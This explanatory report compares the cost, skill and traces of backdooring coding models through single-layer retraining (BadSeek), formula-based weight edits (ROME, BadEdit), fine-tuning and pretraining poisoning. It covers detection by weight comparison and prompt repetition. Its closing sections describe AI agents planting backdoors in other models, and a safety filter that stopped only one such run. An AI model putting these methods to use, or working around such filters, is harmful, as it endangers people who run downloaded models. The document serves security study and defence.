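# The cost and skill needed to backdoor a coding model by weight editing, fine-tuning or pretraining poisoning

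## Coding backdoors, the people who could plant them, and how cost is counted

A coding model is a language model that writes and repairs software. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody built into the model and that appears only under a chosen condition, so nearly every user gets ordinary code while the few who meet the condition get harmful code. There are public demonstrations of three ways to build one in: changing a few chosen weights (the numbers that make up the model), retraining the finished model on a small set of examples, and placing poisoned documents in the text from which the model first learns. Anyone deciding how far to trust a downloaded model has reason to ask which method is cheapest, which requires the least skill and which leaves the least evidence. The answers depend heavily on who plants the backdoor and what counts as a cost.

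### From raw text to a downloadable model

In its research on detecting backdoors, Microsoft divides a language model into two parts: the weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that turns those numbers into output. The tables are arranged in a sequence of layers. Text enters as tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list for the next layer. These intermediate lists are the model's hidden states. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (Shankar, 2025) compares the process to a game of telephone, in which every player hears a phrase, adds some context and passes on a new phrase. The last layer produces a prediction of the next token, then the program appends a token to the text and repeats the process. No entry in the tables corresponds to a line of source code, so a reviewer cannot read a model as they would a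 program.

In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a coding model with 80 billion weights, of which 3 billion are used in any one step. The team took a pretrained general model and trained it further on trillions of tokens, drawn largely from GitHub, where programmers publish and discuss code, and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Whole code repositories alone supplied about 600 billion tokens. Developers call this extra stage mid-training, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the other coding models that include it. Because mid-training can also use public text, poison can enter at either stage, and the term "pretraining corpus" covers the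 text used in both.

Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model example prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The Qwen Team also trained several specialist copies, including one for web development, and taught a single model to imitate them all. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that pretraining data is plentiful but low quality, while fine-tuning data is scarce but high quality. A person could read a few thousand fine-tuning examples, but nobody reads the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

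Some developers keep the finished weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open weights by posting the files on a hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them, run them offline and alter them. The Qwen Team released two sets of weights, one for the base model before post-training and one for the version that follows instructions.

### What counts as a backdoor

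Suppose a coding model does everything its users ask, but whenever it edits one bakery's ordering software, it also adds a comment saying "it looks like rain". The bakery's project is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor. The comment is the payload, what the model does when triggered. A tester makes 200 requests inside the bakery's project and finds the comment in 190 of the answers, an attack success rate of 95%. The tester then makes 1,000 requests about other software and finds the comment twice, a false trigger rate of 0.2%. Neither figure means much without the other, since a model that added the comment to every program would have a 100% attack success rate even though it had no backdoor.

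A backdoored model also has to perform well on prompts without the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports the share of these prompts that a model answers correctly, because an attack that wrecks normal performance is useless, since the owner would notice.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration from the security company AISLE, Mada describes two kinds of trigger. One is a fixed string, such as a rare word. The other is a property of the context, such as a topic, a date or, as with the bakery, the project a file belongs to. Searching a prompt for suspicious text may turn up a fixed string, but a property of the context has no single piece of text to search for. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often set off the backdoor too, so the measured false trigger rate depends a good deal on what the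 tester tried. Requests about a rival bakery's software are a much harder test than requests about a chess program because they are closer to the trigger.

In published demonstrations, researchers often use a harmless marker as the payload, like the remark about rain, because markers are easy to count. A marker is probably easier for a model to learn than a subtle flaw that has to fit each new program, so a high success rate with a marker does not guarantee a similar rate with a damaging payload.

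Malware hidden in a model's files is a separate risk from a backdoor in its weights. It can run as soon as the user loads the files, and Microsoft treats conventional malware scanning as the first line of defence against it. Shankar distinguishes a further risk, that whoever hosts a model can misuse the data users send to it. Scanning the files and running the model on trusted machines address these two risks, but neither removes a backdoor in the weights.

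### Where the three routes enter

In pretraining poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the text a developer gathers for training. The documents link the trigger to the payload, and the developer's own training then installs the backdoor. Researchers measure the amount of poison by the poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples, or the poison rate, which is their share of all the training data. A hundred poisoned documents make a rate of 1% in a corpus of 10,000 documents and 0.001% in a corpus of ten million. The larger corpora used for larger models protect against poisoning only if the backdoor's success depends on the rate rather than the count. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes.

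An attacker can add a backdoor through supervised fine-tuning during the developer's own post-training or at any time after release. They train an existing model further on example prompts and answers, some with the trigger and payload and the rest without. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), this training minimizes L_clean + λL_BD. L_clean rises when the model departs from normal behaviour on clean prompts, L_BD rises when it fails to produce the payload on triggered ones, and λ sets the weight given to the backdoor relative to normal behaviour. To reduce the computation needed, people often train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the full model, and they can merge it into the model afterwards.

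A weight edit also starts from finished weights, but it changes only a few chosen ones, or one layer. The new values can come from a formula or from training, as in Shankar's BadSeek, which retrained only the first layer of a coding model. Even when it uses training, an edit differs from a fine-tune because it changes less of the model.

### Who can touch what

The original publisher, the organisation that trained the model and released its weights, controls the corpus, the fine-tuning examples, the weights and the published description of the model, so it can use all three routes. Shankar points out that it can also upload only the backdoored version, so the public never sees a clean one. An employee could also act alone, and Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats. An insider with the right permissions can use some of the publisher's access without its consent, but has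 to avoid being caught by colleagues or through access logs.

A re-uploader is anyone who takes a released model, alters it and publishes the altered copy. Re-uploaders have the weights and can edit or fine-tune them at leisure, but they can't alter the original training corpus because that training run is over. Their main difficulty is probably getting people to choose the copy. Mada recounts a demonstration called PoisonGPT, which put a model that inserted falsehoods on a public hub, where it looked just like the genuine one.

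An outside poisoner puts text where a developer may collect it for training, and never touches the weights. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public GitHub repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, after which users could get around the model's safety guardrails. The outsider can't control how the developer processes the text before training. The Qwen Team, for example, filtered the GitHub material it collected and had another model rewrite web pages into a standard format, so a planted page might be removed or reworded. NIST adds that some developers gather fine-tuning data from large numbers of people, which may also give outsiders a way into post-training.

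NIST's taxonomy separates attackers by capability in much the same way. An outside poisoner has "training data control" over part of the corpus. A re-uploader has "model control", the ability to modify the weights. An original publisher has both kinds of control.

### What a signature proves

Google (2025) notes that the hubs models pass through between stages create repeated opportunities to tamper with the weights. The usual remedy is a digital signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains the procedure. The publisher computes a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The publisher then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it under an identity that others can check. The downloader verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. IBM offers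 signatures for its models that users can check against a named IBM identity, though it still calls the feature experimental.

A match establishes who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. Against a re-uploader this is worth a lot. Google (2023) wrote that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because the altered copy either fails the check or leads back to whoever signed it. (The downloader does have to run the check, and the original publisher has to have signed something in the first place.)

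A signature does almost nothing against the other two actors. A publisher that planted a backdoor can sign its own files, and one that unknowingly trained on an outsider's poisoned data will sign in good faith. The check will succeed in both cases. CoSAI says that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Publishers can also attach signed claims about the data and process behind a model, but the reliability of these claims depends on the signer's honesty, and CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is to trust that party less in future. CoSAI also warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so it wants models signed as early as possible.

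### Counting the cost

"Cheap" can mean several things here, and a route that looks cheap on one measure may be expensive on another.

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Computing | Processor time, in hours on a given chip or in money |
| Data | Examples or documents that somebody must write or collect |
| Skill | Knowledge needed to carry the work out |
| Access | What the person must reach: public websites, released weights or a developer's internal systems |
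| Time | Everything from first attempt to working backdoor, waiting included |
| People | How many must know that the backdoor exists |

Security evaluators have long scored attacks in a similar way. Common Criteria (2022), the evaluation method for an international standard on the security of IT products, adds up points for elapsed time, expertise, inside knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment. A layman scores 0 for expertise, a proficient person 3, an expert 6, and experts in several distinct fields 8. Work that takes a day or less scores 0 for time, and work that takes over six months scores 19. According to the method, nobody has proven these values mathematically, and one factor can substitute for another, as when expertise or better equipment saves time.

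That scale accounts for the fact that people with little expertise can use a tool once experts have built it and given it away, so the skill needed to invent a method differs from the skill needed to repeat it. It doesn't account for the difficulty of keeping a secret among accomplices, and several proficient people still score 3. For a company, the number of people who know may matter more than any other figure, since each of them can talk, so the table gives it a separate row.

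The largest source of confusion is the gap between marginal and total cost. Marginal cost is what the backdoor adds to spending the publisher would have made anyway:

marginal cost = spending with the backdoor − spending without it

The Qwen Team paid for trillions of tokens of training and some 800,000 synthetic programming tasks because it wanted a good coding model. A publisher in that position would spend the same amount with or without a backdoor. A re-uploader gets the model free, and an outside poisoner leaves the developer to pay for training. Mada reports about $30 of computing, one person and a single GPU (the type of chip that trains models). That sum leaves out the labour of assembling the examples and the original training of the models, which other companies had already paid for. Research budgets can instead overstate an attacker's costs, because a laboratory may have to train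 whole models to find out whether pretraining poison works, and an attacker doesn't have to pay for that experiment.

### Five kinds of trace

A trace is any evidence of a backdoor that an examiner could later find. It can lie in five places.

- **Weights.** Khilar compares a suspect model with a reference model, a clean copy the examiner trusts, by subtracting one table of weights from the other: ΔW = W − W_ref. The difference contains everything that changed, innocent changes included. The base model that the Qwen Team released could serve as a reference for its finished model, but the subtraction would then return the whole of post-training.
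- **Behaviour.** The payload itself, if a test happens to meet the trigger, and any oddities in how the model responds to near misses.
- **Data.** Poisoned documents or fine-tuning examples that survive in a developer's storage, on a re-uploader's disk or on the public web.
- **Records.** Access logs, lists of data sources, computing bills, signed manifests and saved versions of the model. Banerjee and Aarne urge developers to keep logs that nobody can quietly rewrite and to record where their training data came from.
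- **People's knowledge.** What staff did, saw or heard. Common Criteria evaluators visit development sites and interview employees to learn whether practice matches the written procedures.

Someone who has only downloaded a model can examine its weights and behaviour, and perhaps search the public web for planted text. They can't access the publisher's private data, records or staff unless the publisher cooperates or an authority compels it to.

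## BadSeek: retraining the first layer of a coding model

The programmer Shrivu Shankar retrained the first of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a free coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and published the result as BadSeek. A hosting company's listing, *sshh12/badseek-v2* (2025), dates the upload to 6 February 2025. When instructed to act as a web developer, BadSeek adds a line that makes the page load a script from Shankar's website. When instructed to filter email, it classes messages from Shankar's domain as safe even when they are malicious.

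The name refers to DeepSeek, whose R1 model was then at the centre of an argument about Chinese AI. Some people wanted R1 banned. Others replied that anyone could download the weights and run them offline, where no data would reach China, so there was little to fear. Shankar built BadSeek to show that this reply overlooked a risk. Posting on the programmers' forum Hacker News as sshh12, in *Show HN*, Shankar traced the project to a widespread feeling that nothing can go wrong with a model run locally. (BadSeek contains nothing of DeepSeek's, and one reader there wondered whether the name was misleading.)

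Shankar had only the access of someone who re-uploads a model. He labelled the model as backdoored and published the training data with it. Schneier on Security's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) reported the work and called it "scary research".

### An instruction nobody gave

Software built on a language model usually puts a system prompt before the user's input, which is a standing instruction such as telling the model it is a database administrator. BadSeek's first layer makes the rest of the model treat one system prompt as if it were another.

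Changing only the first layer can backdoor the model because no other layer works directly on the incoming text. If the first layer produces the hidden states of a different prompt, the later layers have no copy of the original prompt to correct the error. In the game of telephone that *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* uses as an analogy, the first player mishears the phrase and the others pass the mistake on unchanged.

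Take the bakery again. Its ordering software sends the system prompt "You help maintain a bakery's website." Somebody who wants the remark about rain to appear writes a second version, "You help maintain a bakery's website. Add the comment 'it looks like rain' to every file." They run the second version through the original first layer and record the hidden states that come out. Then they run the first version, the innocent one, through a copy of that layer and adjust the copy's weights until its output resembles the recording. In symbols, training aims for

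L₁′(s, u) ≈ L₁(t, u)

where L₁ is the original first layer, L₁′ the retrained one, s the source prompt that the software really sends, t the target prompt that nobody sends, and u the user's message. The retrained layer then goes back into the model, in front of 27 layers that nobody has touched. Those layers respond roughly as they would have responded to the second version, and the comment about rain appears.

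This training includes no examples of bad code, because the untouched layers can already write a web page that loads an outside script and already follow system prompts. As a result, the method can presumably produce only what the original model would have done if openly told to. If a flaw is too subtle for Qwen2.5-Coder to write on request, BadSeek probably can't write it either.

BadSeek's new weights came from ordinary training, and a commenter on Hacker News correctly called the model a fine-tune. Shankar's summary in the same thread, that the project "modified only the first decoder layer", could be misread to mean that someone calculated the new weights and wrote them in directly, a method that does exist. BadSeek counts as a weight edit only because the training was limited to one layer.

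### Three constraints

A conventional fine-tune could have produced similar behaviour. Shankar says the reason for not using one was a set of three constraints adopted to make the exploit "more believable".

The altered model had to have the same number and arrangement of weights as a clean one, use the same tokens and run on the same code. This ruled out methods that leave an extra component in the download, such as a separate LoRA adapter. Accordingly, sshh12's *badseek-v2* on Hugging Face consists of standard weight files, settings and vocabulary lists, with no added program code. The platform's malware scan marks all four weight files "Safe", although they contain the backdoor.

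Shankar also wanted the model to behave exactly as the original would under a different system prompt, without needing any examples of backdoored output. This ruled out supervised fine-tuning on triggered prompts and harmful answers, and it saves labour because nobody has to write or generate those answers. Anyone who found the training data would still understand it at a glance, because each target prompt states in plain English what the model is supposed to do for the attacker.

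The last constraint was that most weights should keep their original values, with changes to "ideally only parts" of the first layer. Shankar excluded merged LoRA adapters because they would normally alter many layers, even though they would satisfy the rule against extra components.

### What half an hour leaves out

Shankar reports that training a reliable backdoor took fewer than 100 system prompts and 30 minutes on one A6000, a workstation graphics card. The post gives no price, but at an assumed rental rate of $1 an hour, the run would cost 50 cents.

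*Backdoored Model*, the model's published description, lists 73 pairs of source and target prompts, which would take perhaps an afternoon to write. The training program combined each pair with 200 ordinary user messages from an existing public collection, producing about 14,600 training inputs. The Hacker News summary shortens this to "<100 examples", which counts the handwritten pairs and so isn't comparable to the thousands of training inputs in some other fine-tune.

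The half hour also covers only one successful run. It excludes the time Shankar spent devising the method, writing the program and trying things that failed. The published model is labelled "v2", so there was presumably at least one earlier attempt. The half hour also excludes the training of the original model, which was by far the most expensive step and which Alibaba paid for. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes continued training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens.

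The skill required is harder to quantify. The usual fine-tuning tools take prompts and answers, but this method needed a program that captures a layer's hidden states and trains only that layer to match them. Inventing it takes a good working knowledge of how these models are structured, but not a research team, since Shankar did it alone. He then released the code, so an imitator mainly has to write the prompts.

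### How much of the model is one layer?

The post doesn't give the first layer's size, but Hui and colleagues publish the dimensions needed to calculate it. The model represents each token as a list of 3,584 numbers. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's list separately. Nearly all of the layer's weights are in seven matrices.

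| Part of the layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, query and output matrices | 2 × 3,584 × 3,584 | 25.7 million |
| Attention, key and value matrices | 2 × 3,584 × 512 | 3.7 million |
| Feed-forward, three matrices | 3 × 3,584 × 18,944 | 203.7 million |
| Whole layer | | 233.1 million |

The 512 comes from four key-value heads of 128 numbers each. A few thousand further weights, for offsets and scaling, are too few to affect the total. Unsloth's *Qwen2.5 Coder 7B Instruct*, a copy of the official model description, gives 7.61 billion weights altogether, of which 6.53 billion lie outside the vocabulary tables. Twenty-eight layers of 233.1 million come to 6.53 billion, so the arithmetic agrees with the published figure. One layer's share of the whole is

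233.1 million ÷ 7.61 billion ≈ 3.1%

The 3% figure is an upper limit, because Shankar hoped to change only parts of the layer and does not report how many weights changed. It could still mean a couple of hundred million changed weights, since the layer holds nearly half as many as the entire smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model, which has about 500 million. All of the model's input also passes through this layer.

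### What the published evidence supports

BadSeek can clearly do what Shankar describes, since the post shows examples, the weights are public and independent users have produced the payload themselves. Shankar calls the backdoor "reliable" but gives no attack success rate, false trigger rate or number of trials.

The model description lists six test prompts but no results. Three use system prompts that appear word for word in the training list, and two more use a close variant of one. Only the sixth, for a Python developer, uses a system prompt that is clearly new, so even perfect scores would reveal little about how well the backdoor works on prompts that Shankar didn't write. Two of the tests make the same request for a password, one with and one without a claim to belong to the favoured domain. This comparison is well designed, and running it many times would give a success rate and a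 false trigger rate for that role.

Two Hacker News readers reported informal trials. One entered a web-development prompt from the post and got clean code. The other asked for a login form in two slightly different ways and got the planted line both times. Two successes in three trials are consistent with a wide range of success rates. A backdoor that works 40% of the time would give that result in 29% of sets of three trials, and one that works 90% of the time would give it in 24%. The two readers also may not have run the model in the same way.

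Shankar also said in the announcement that BadSeek behaves identically to the base model whenever the conditions for the backdoor are absent. No benchmark results support this, although Hui and colleagues had already scored the base model on more than ten tests of coding and related skills, which could have been used for comparison. The other 27 layers are unchanged, which is some reason to expect only a small loss of ability. But those layers depend entirely on the first layer's output, so damage to that layer could affect everything the model does.

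"Absent" also applies to fewer cases than it suggests, because the 73 source prompts include the standard one from Alibaba's own usage example, a generic programming assistant and the opening lines of prompts for well-known chatbots and a coding tool. Someone who copied the official example and ran it on BadSeek would already have a doctored prompt, though the change only affects who counts as an administrator. This breadth is convenient for a demonstration but would be a liability in an attack, because a tester would have many chances to run into the altered behaviour.

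A user can expose BadSeek's backdoor by asking the model for its instructions and comparing the answer with the real ones. Shankar lists this among the possible defences in the post and concedes that it works on BadSeek. The later layers receive hidden states that correspond to the target prompt, so when a user asks the model to repeat its prompt, those layers work from the target. The reader who got the planted line saw the same effect without asking about the prompt, as the model said it had included the script "as per your requirement", though the reader had not asked for it.

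This test takes little effort and doesn't require guessing the trigger or the payload. A company knows its own system prompt, so it can ask the model to repeat its instructions under that prompt and look for anything the company didn't write. Models sometimes misreport their instructions even without a backdoor, so it would be sensible to ask the original model the same question.

### What a comparison of weights would reveal

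Shankar writes that one can't decipher the change by comparing BadSeek's weights with the original model's, and includes a plot of the difference to illustrate this. Shankar adds that a bad actor could pass off the difference as a small improvement, or as rounding errors from quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

Shankar is right that it is hard to see what the altered weights do, but it is easy to see where they are. If the third constraint held, subtracting a clean copy's weights from the altered model's would give zero for 27 layers and the vocabulary tables, and nonzero values only in the first layer. Rounding errors would not produce this pattern, because quantisation normally affects weights throughout a model. An improvement confined to the first layer is conceivable but odd, and anyone who claimed one would need to explain it. Leaving most weights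 untouched helps preserve the model's behaviour, but it also makes the alteration more conspicuous to anyone who has a clean copy.

Comparing weights immediately reveals a change, but not its purpose. Secondary accounts have blurred this distinction. Bild, for example, writes in *Model Behavior* that changing one layer made the backdoor nearly impossible to detect by comparing weights.

Comparing an altered model's weights with the original's can sometimes reveal the purpose of the change too. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is a contestant's account of a public challenge to find hidden behaviour in language models. The practice model was an altered Qwen2.5-7B, a close relative of the one Shankar used. The contestant subtracted the original weights to find which parts had changed. When the contestant scaled up the difference about fivefold, the model recited its payload, the digits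 of the golden ratio spelled out in words, which suggested that the trigger was related to mathematics. The contestant solved only one of the three far larger models in the challenge. Zhong and Raghunathan, in *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, likewise find that the main directions of a weight difference correspond to behaviour that fine-tuning added.

These results show that "currently impossible", Shankar's phrase in early 2025, was too strong as a general statement. The same methods may not expose BadSeek, though, because its 73 altered prompts might produce a jumble when amplified. In a more recent benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

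All these comparisons need a reference model, which BadSeek has because Alibaba published the original.

### The harder versions in the post

Shankar answers most of the proposed defences by describing versions of BadSeek that would get past them. Shankar built none of these versions, and some are more convincing than others.

Shankar argues in the post that large-scale testing would miss the backdoor if the model misbehaved only under one specific system prompt, which he calls trivial to arrange. This is plausible because the method already works prompt by prompt, but preventing other prompts from setting off the backdoor may be harder than choosing a narrow trigger. In the Jane Street practice model, the intended trigger was a precise request about the digits of pi, but questions about other constants also set it off. The contestant attributed this to the difficulty of very specific fine-tuning.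 That model was trained with a different method, so BadSeek's might do better or worse.

Shankar also considers it trivial to train the model to recite its innocent instructions when asked. This would close BadSeek's most obvious gap, but the model would have to follow one prompt while reporting another. Shankar further claims that a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, would be nearly as easy to corrupt, with harmless working followed by harmful code. BadSeek gives some reason to doubt this, because it revealed the false "requirement" in a short note after the code, and pages of written reasoning would create many more chances for that to happen.

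The argument about code review is stronger. Developers often run generated code on their own machines before a colleague reads it, so a malicious line, even one as visible as BadSeek's, may already have caused harm by the time it is reviewed. Shankar also says that a payload could be as small as a typo in a package name, but did not try this with BadSeek.

The post closes with a scenario modelled on Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. An intelligence agency replaces the weights of a popular open model, either with the publisher's secret help or by infiltrating Hugging Face, and an adversary installs the model on a military network cut off from the internet. BadSeek, which took half an hour to train on a graphics card, is persuasive evidence that such weights would cost little to make. It doesn't show how much it would cost to recruit a publisher or break into a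 hub, which would be a separate operation with its own staff, expenses and witnesses.

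## Edits calculated directly, by formula or by an AI agent

Shankar found BadSeek's new weights by training. Other researchers calculate the new values directly with a formula, or let an AI agent study the model and decide what to change. Both techniques began as ways to correct or improve models and have since produced working backdoors, but the payloads so far have been much simpler than insecure code.

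### A layer as a store of facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a language model stores facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They gave factual prompts to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and recorded its hidden states. Then they scrambled the subject's name, which usually made the model lose the correct answer, and restored the recorded states one at a time to see which ones recovered it. Across 1,000 facts, some of the most effective states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward parts of those layers and little from attention.

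They concluded that a feed-forward matrix works like a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that represents the subject. Multiplying it by the matrix gives a value, another list, which represents what the model recalls about that subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes the value for one key and disturbs the others as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

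Here W is the original matrix and Ŵ is the edited one. The key to be changed is k\*, and its new value is v\*. The matrix currently gives Wk\* for that key, so the correction needed is v\* − Wk\*. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the existing keys and ᵀ swaps rows and columns, so C measures how much those keys overlap. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Λ is a column of numbers and (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is a row, so their product is a rank-one matrix, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row.

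### The formula with two numbers

Suppose that keys and values contain two numbers each, instead of thousands, and that a bakery's assistant has stored two facts. Tuesday's loaf has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 0), which stands for rye. Wednesday's loaf has the key (1, 1) and the value (2, 3), which stands for sourdough. Written row by row, the matrix that links them is

W = [2, 0 | 0, 3]

The bakery now switches Tuesday's loaf to wheat, which has the value (0, 2). The correction is (0, 2) − (2, 0) = (−2, 2). The obvious fix is to add this to the first column of W, but both keys begin with 1, so Wednesday's value would change too, from (2, 3) to (0, 5). The formula uses C to avoid this:

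C = [2, 1 | 1, 1]

C⁻¹ = [1, −1 | −1, 2]

C⁻¹k\* = (1, −1)

Multiplying (1, −1) by Tuesday's key gives 1, and multiplying it by Wednesday's key gives 0, so the correction applies in full to Tuesday and not at all to Wednesday. Λ is (−2, 2) ÷ 1, and the edited matrix is

Ŵ = [2, 0 | 0, 3] + [−2, 2 | 2, −2] = [0, 2 | 2, 1]

Tuesday's key now gives (0, 2), wheat, and Wednesday's still gives (2, 3), sourdough.

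All four numbers in the matrix changed, although only one fact did. A rank-one edit therefore has a simple form but can alter millions of weights. The edit also changed the value of a third key, (0, 1), which was not in K when we calculated C, from (0, 3) to (2, 1). Real matrices have room for thousands of independent keys, but Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text, so a real edit will also change some associations unintentionally.

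The formula covers only the insertion. To get k\*, Meng and colleagues averaged the model's internal states over short texts ending in the subject's name. To get v\*, they kept the weights fixed and used gradients, as in training, to search for a value that made the model give the new answer. ROME made the model give the new answer in 99.8% of 10,000 tests, compared with 99.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. ROME's main advantage was that the model also gave the new answer to reworded questions, while its answers about other subjects stayed the same.

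### From one false fact to a backdoor

PoisonGPT, the planted model that Mada describes, was made with a single ROME edit. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin report that their company, Mithril Security, edited GPT-J-6B, a free model with six billion weights, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edit needed one statement as input. It had no trigger beyond the subject of the question, so anyone who asked about the first moon landing could get the false answer.

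The altered model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises hateful language. Huynh and Hardouin took this as evidence that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits, but there is little reason to expect a false fact about the moon to affect the score. The company was also promoting a product for proving where models come from. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the project a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt" and reported just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the page. Huynh thought most of the people who downloaded the model knew what it was.

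A true backdoor is harder to write in this way because a trigger word can appear in any sentence and its hidden state differs between sentences, so a single key can't represent them all. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculated a separate key and value for each of 15 example sentences and inserted them in batches. It also added matching edits from clean versions of the same sentences to preserve the model's normal answers.

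On text classification, the edits took 120 seconds for GPT-2 XL and 380 seconds for GPT-J. Fully fine-tuning the models on 67,349 examples took more than two hours for GPT-2 XL and more than four for GPT-J. The edits changed roughly 2% and 3% of the weights, respectively, about the same share as BadSeek's single layer. Li and colleagues tested four tasks: classifying reviews by sentiment, classifying news by topic, completing a fact about someone's native language, and setting the tone of a conversational reply. Attack success rates were between 96% and 100%. On the two classification tasks, the backdoor still worked at least 85% of the time after further fine-tuning on clean data.

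Performance without the trigger barely changed, but it was low to begin with. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL classified 57.8% of the reviews correctly without examples in the prompt, compared with 50% for random guessing. None of the tasks involved code, and in three of the four the payload was a fixed label or fact.

The method does less well on newer models and longer answers. *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested edits meant to make safety-trained models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. BadEdit and plain ROME succeeded between 41% and 71% of the time on three models with seven or eight billion weights. The edited models often began by agreeing, then refused partway through the answer. The paper's own method also suppresses refusals, and it raised success to between 59% and 88%, at about a minute per edit. These figures aren't directly comparable with BadEdit's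 original results, because the task is different. But the later refusals suggest that it is much easier to control an answer's opening words than the whole answer, and a coding payload may depend on what comes later.

### Handing the job to an agent

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models can read another model's weights and rewrite them to meet a goal given in plain English. They called this weight-space programming. Within weeks, *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether the method could install a backdoor.

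Five AI models received the weights of three small targets: a network that reads handwritten digits, one that recognises objects in tiny pictures, and a language model with half a billion weights that sorts news articles. The five had no examples of the task, could not run the target or use gradients, and got no feedback on their results. All five backdoored the digit reader, where GPT-6 Astra changed six weights. Four backdoored the picture network. Only Astra backdoored the language model, with an attack success rate of 100%, a false trigger rate of 0.95% and 0.02% of the weights changed. The other four had attack success rates of at most 3.5% on the language model.

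Edits that changed fewer weights did not always do less damage. Among the successful edits to the picture network, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's changed the fewest weights but cut accuracy on clean images from 92% to 69%. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the attempts, so a 100% attack success rate describes only the edited model they tested, not the chance that a new request would work. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, found that AI models still lack the precision to repair large language models without serious collateral damage.

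### TrojanMaxxing

Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, gave agents more help and harder targets. They had two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, edit five vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Three screen images for unsafe content, and two answer questions about text in pictures, such as receipts. When the trigger was present, a screening model was supposed to rate any image safe, and a text-reading model was supposed to answer every question with the same four-digit number.

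Each agent worked in a sealed environment with no internet access. It could inspect the target, run it on a small set of sample images, alter weights and submit candidates to a separate program that returned only overall scores. The rules forbade gradients, training loops and automated search. The agent also designed the trigger, a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The edited weights worked roughly by detecting this pattern and carrying the signal through parts of the model that ordinary images barely activated, until the signal forced the chosen answer.

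| Target | Agent | Attack success rate | Weights changed | API fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (screening) | Opus 5.5 | 93–98% | 0.003% | $22.52 |
| LlavaGuard (screening) | Mythos 5.2 | halted | none | $8.34 |
| QwenGuard (screening) | Opus 5.5 | 98–100% | 0.019% | $15.07 |
| QwenGuard (screening) | Mythos 5.2 | 98–100% | 0.023% | $18.95 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (screening) | Opus 5.5 | 98–100% | 0.015% | $9.80 |
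| ShieldGemma 2 (screening) | Mythos 5.2 | 98–100% | 0.0003% | $29.12 |
| PaliGemma (reading) | Opus 5.5 | 100% | 0.014% | about $10 |
| Qwen2-VL (reading) | Opus 5.5 | 78–100% | 0.003% | about $21 |

The ranges cover three sets of test images for each target. The 78% came from scanned receipts, and most of the failures were on tall, narrow ones. In those failures, the model gave a garbled version of the planted number, never the right answer. On clean images, scores stayed within two percentage points of the original model's.

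The API fees don't include the hardware, a server with an 80-gigabyte A100 graphics card. The completed screening runs took between 58 and 142 minutes, so renting the server at an assumed $2 an hour would add about $5 for the longest run. The fees also don't cover the work of building the sealed environment, the tools, the scoring program and the written instructions. Dabholkar and colleagues say that a backdoor now requires simply "asking an agent to do it", which is fair for someone who reuses their set-up but understates the work needed to build it.

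Anthropic's safety filter stopped one of the eight runs. Mythos had been working on LlavaGuard for 30 minutes and had not yet run the target. Mythos completed two very similar jobs, and Opus completed all five of its own, so the filter was an unreliable obstacle.

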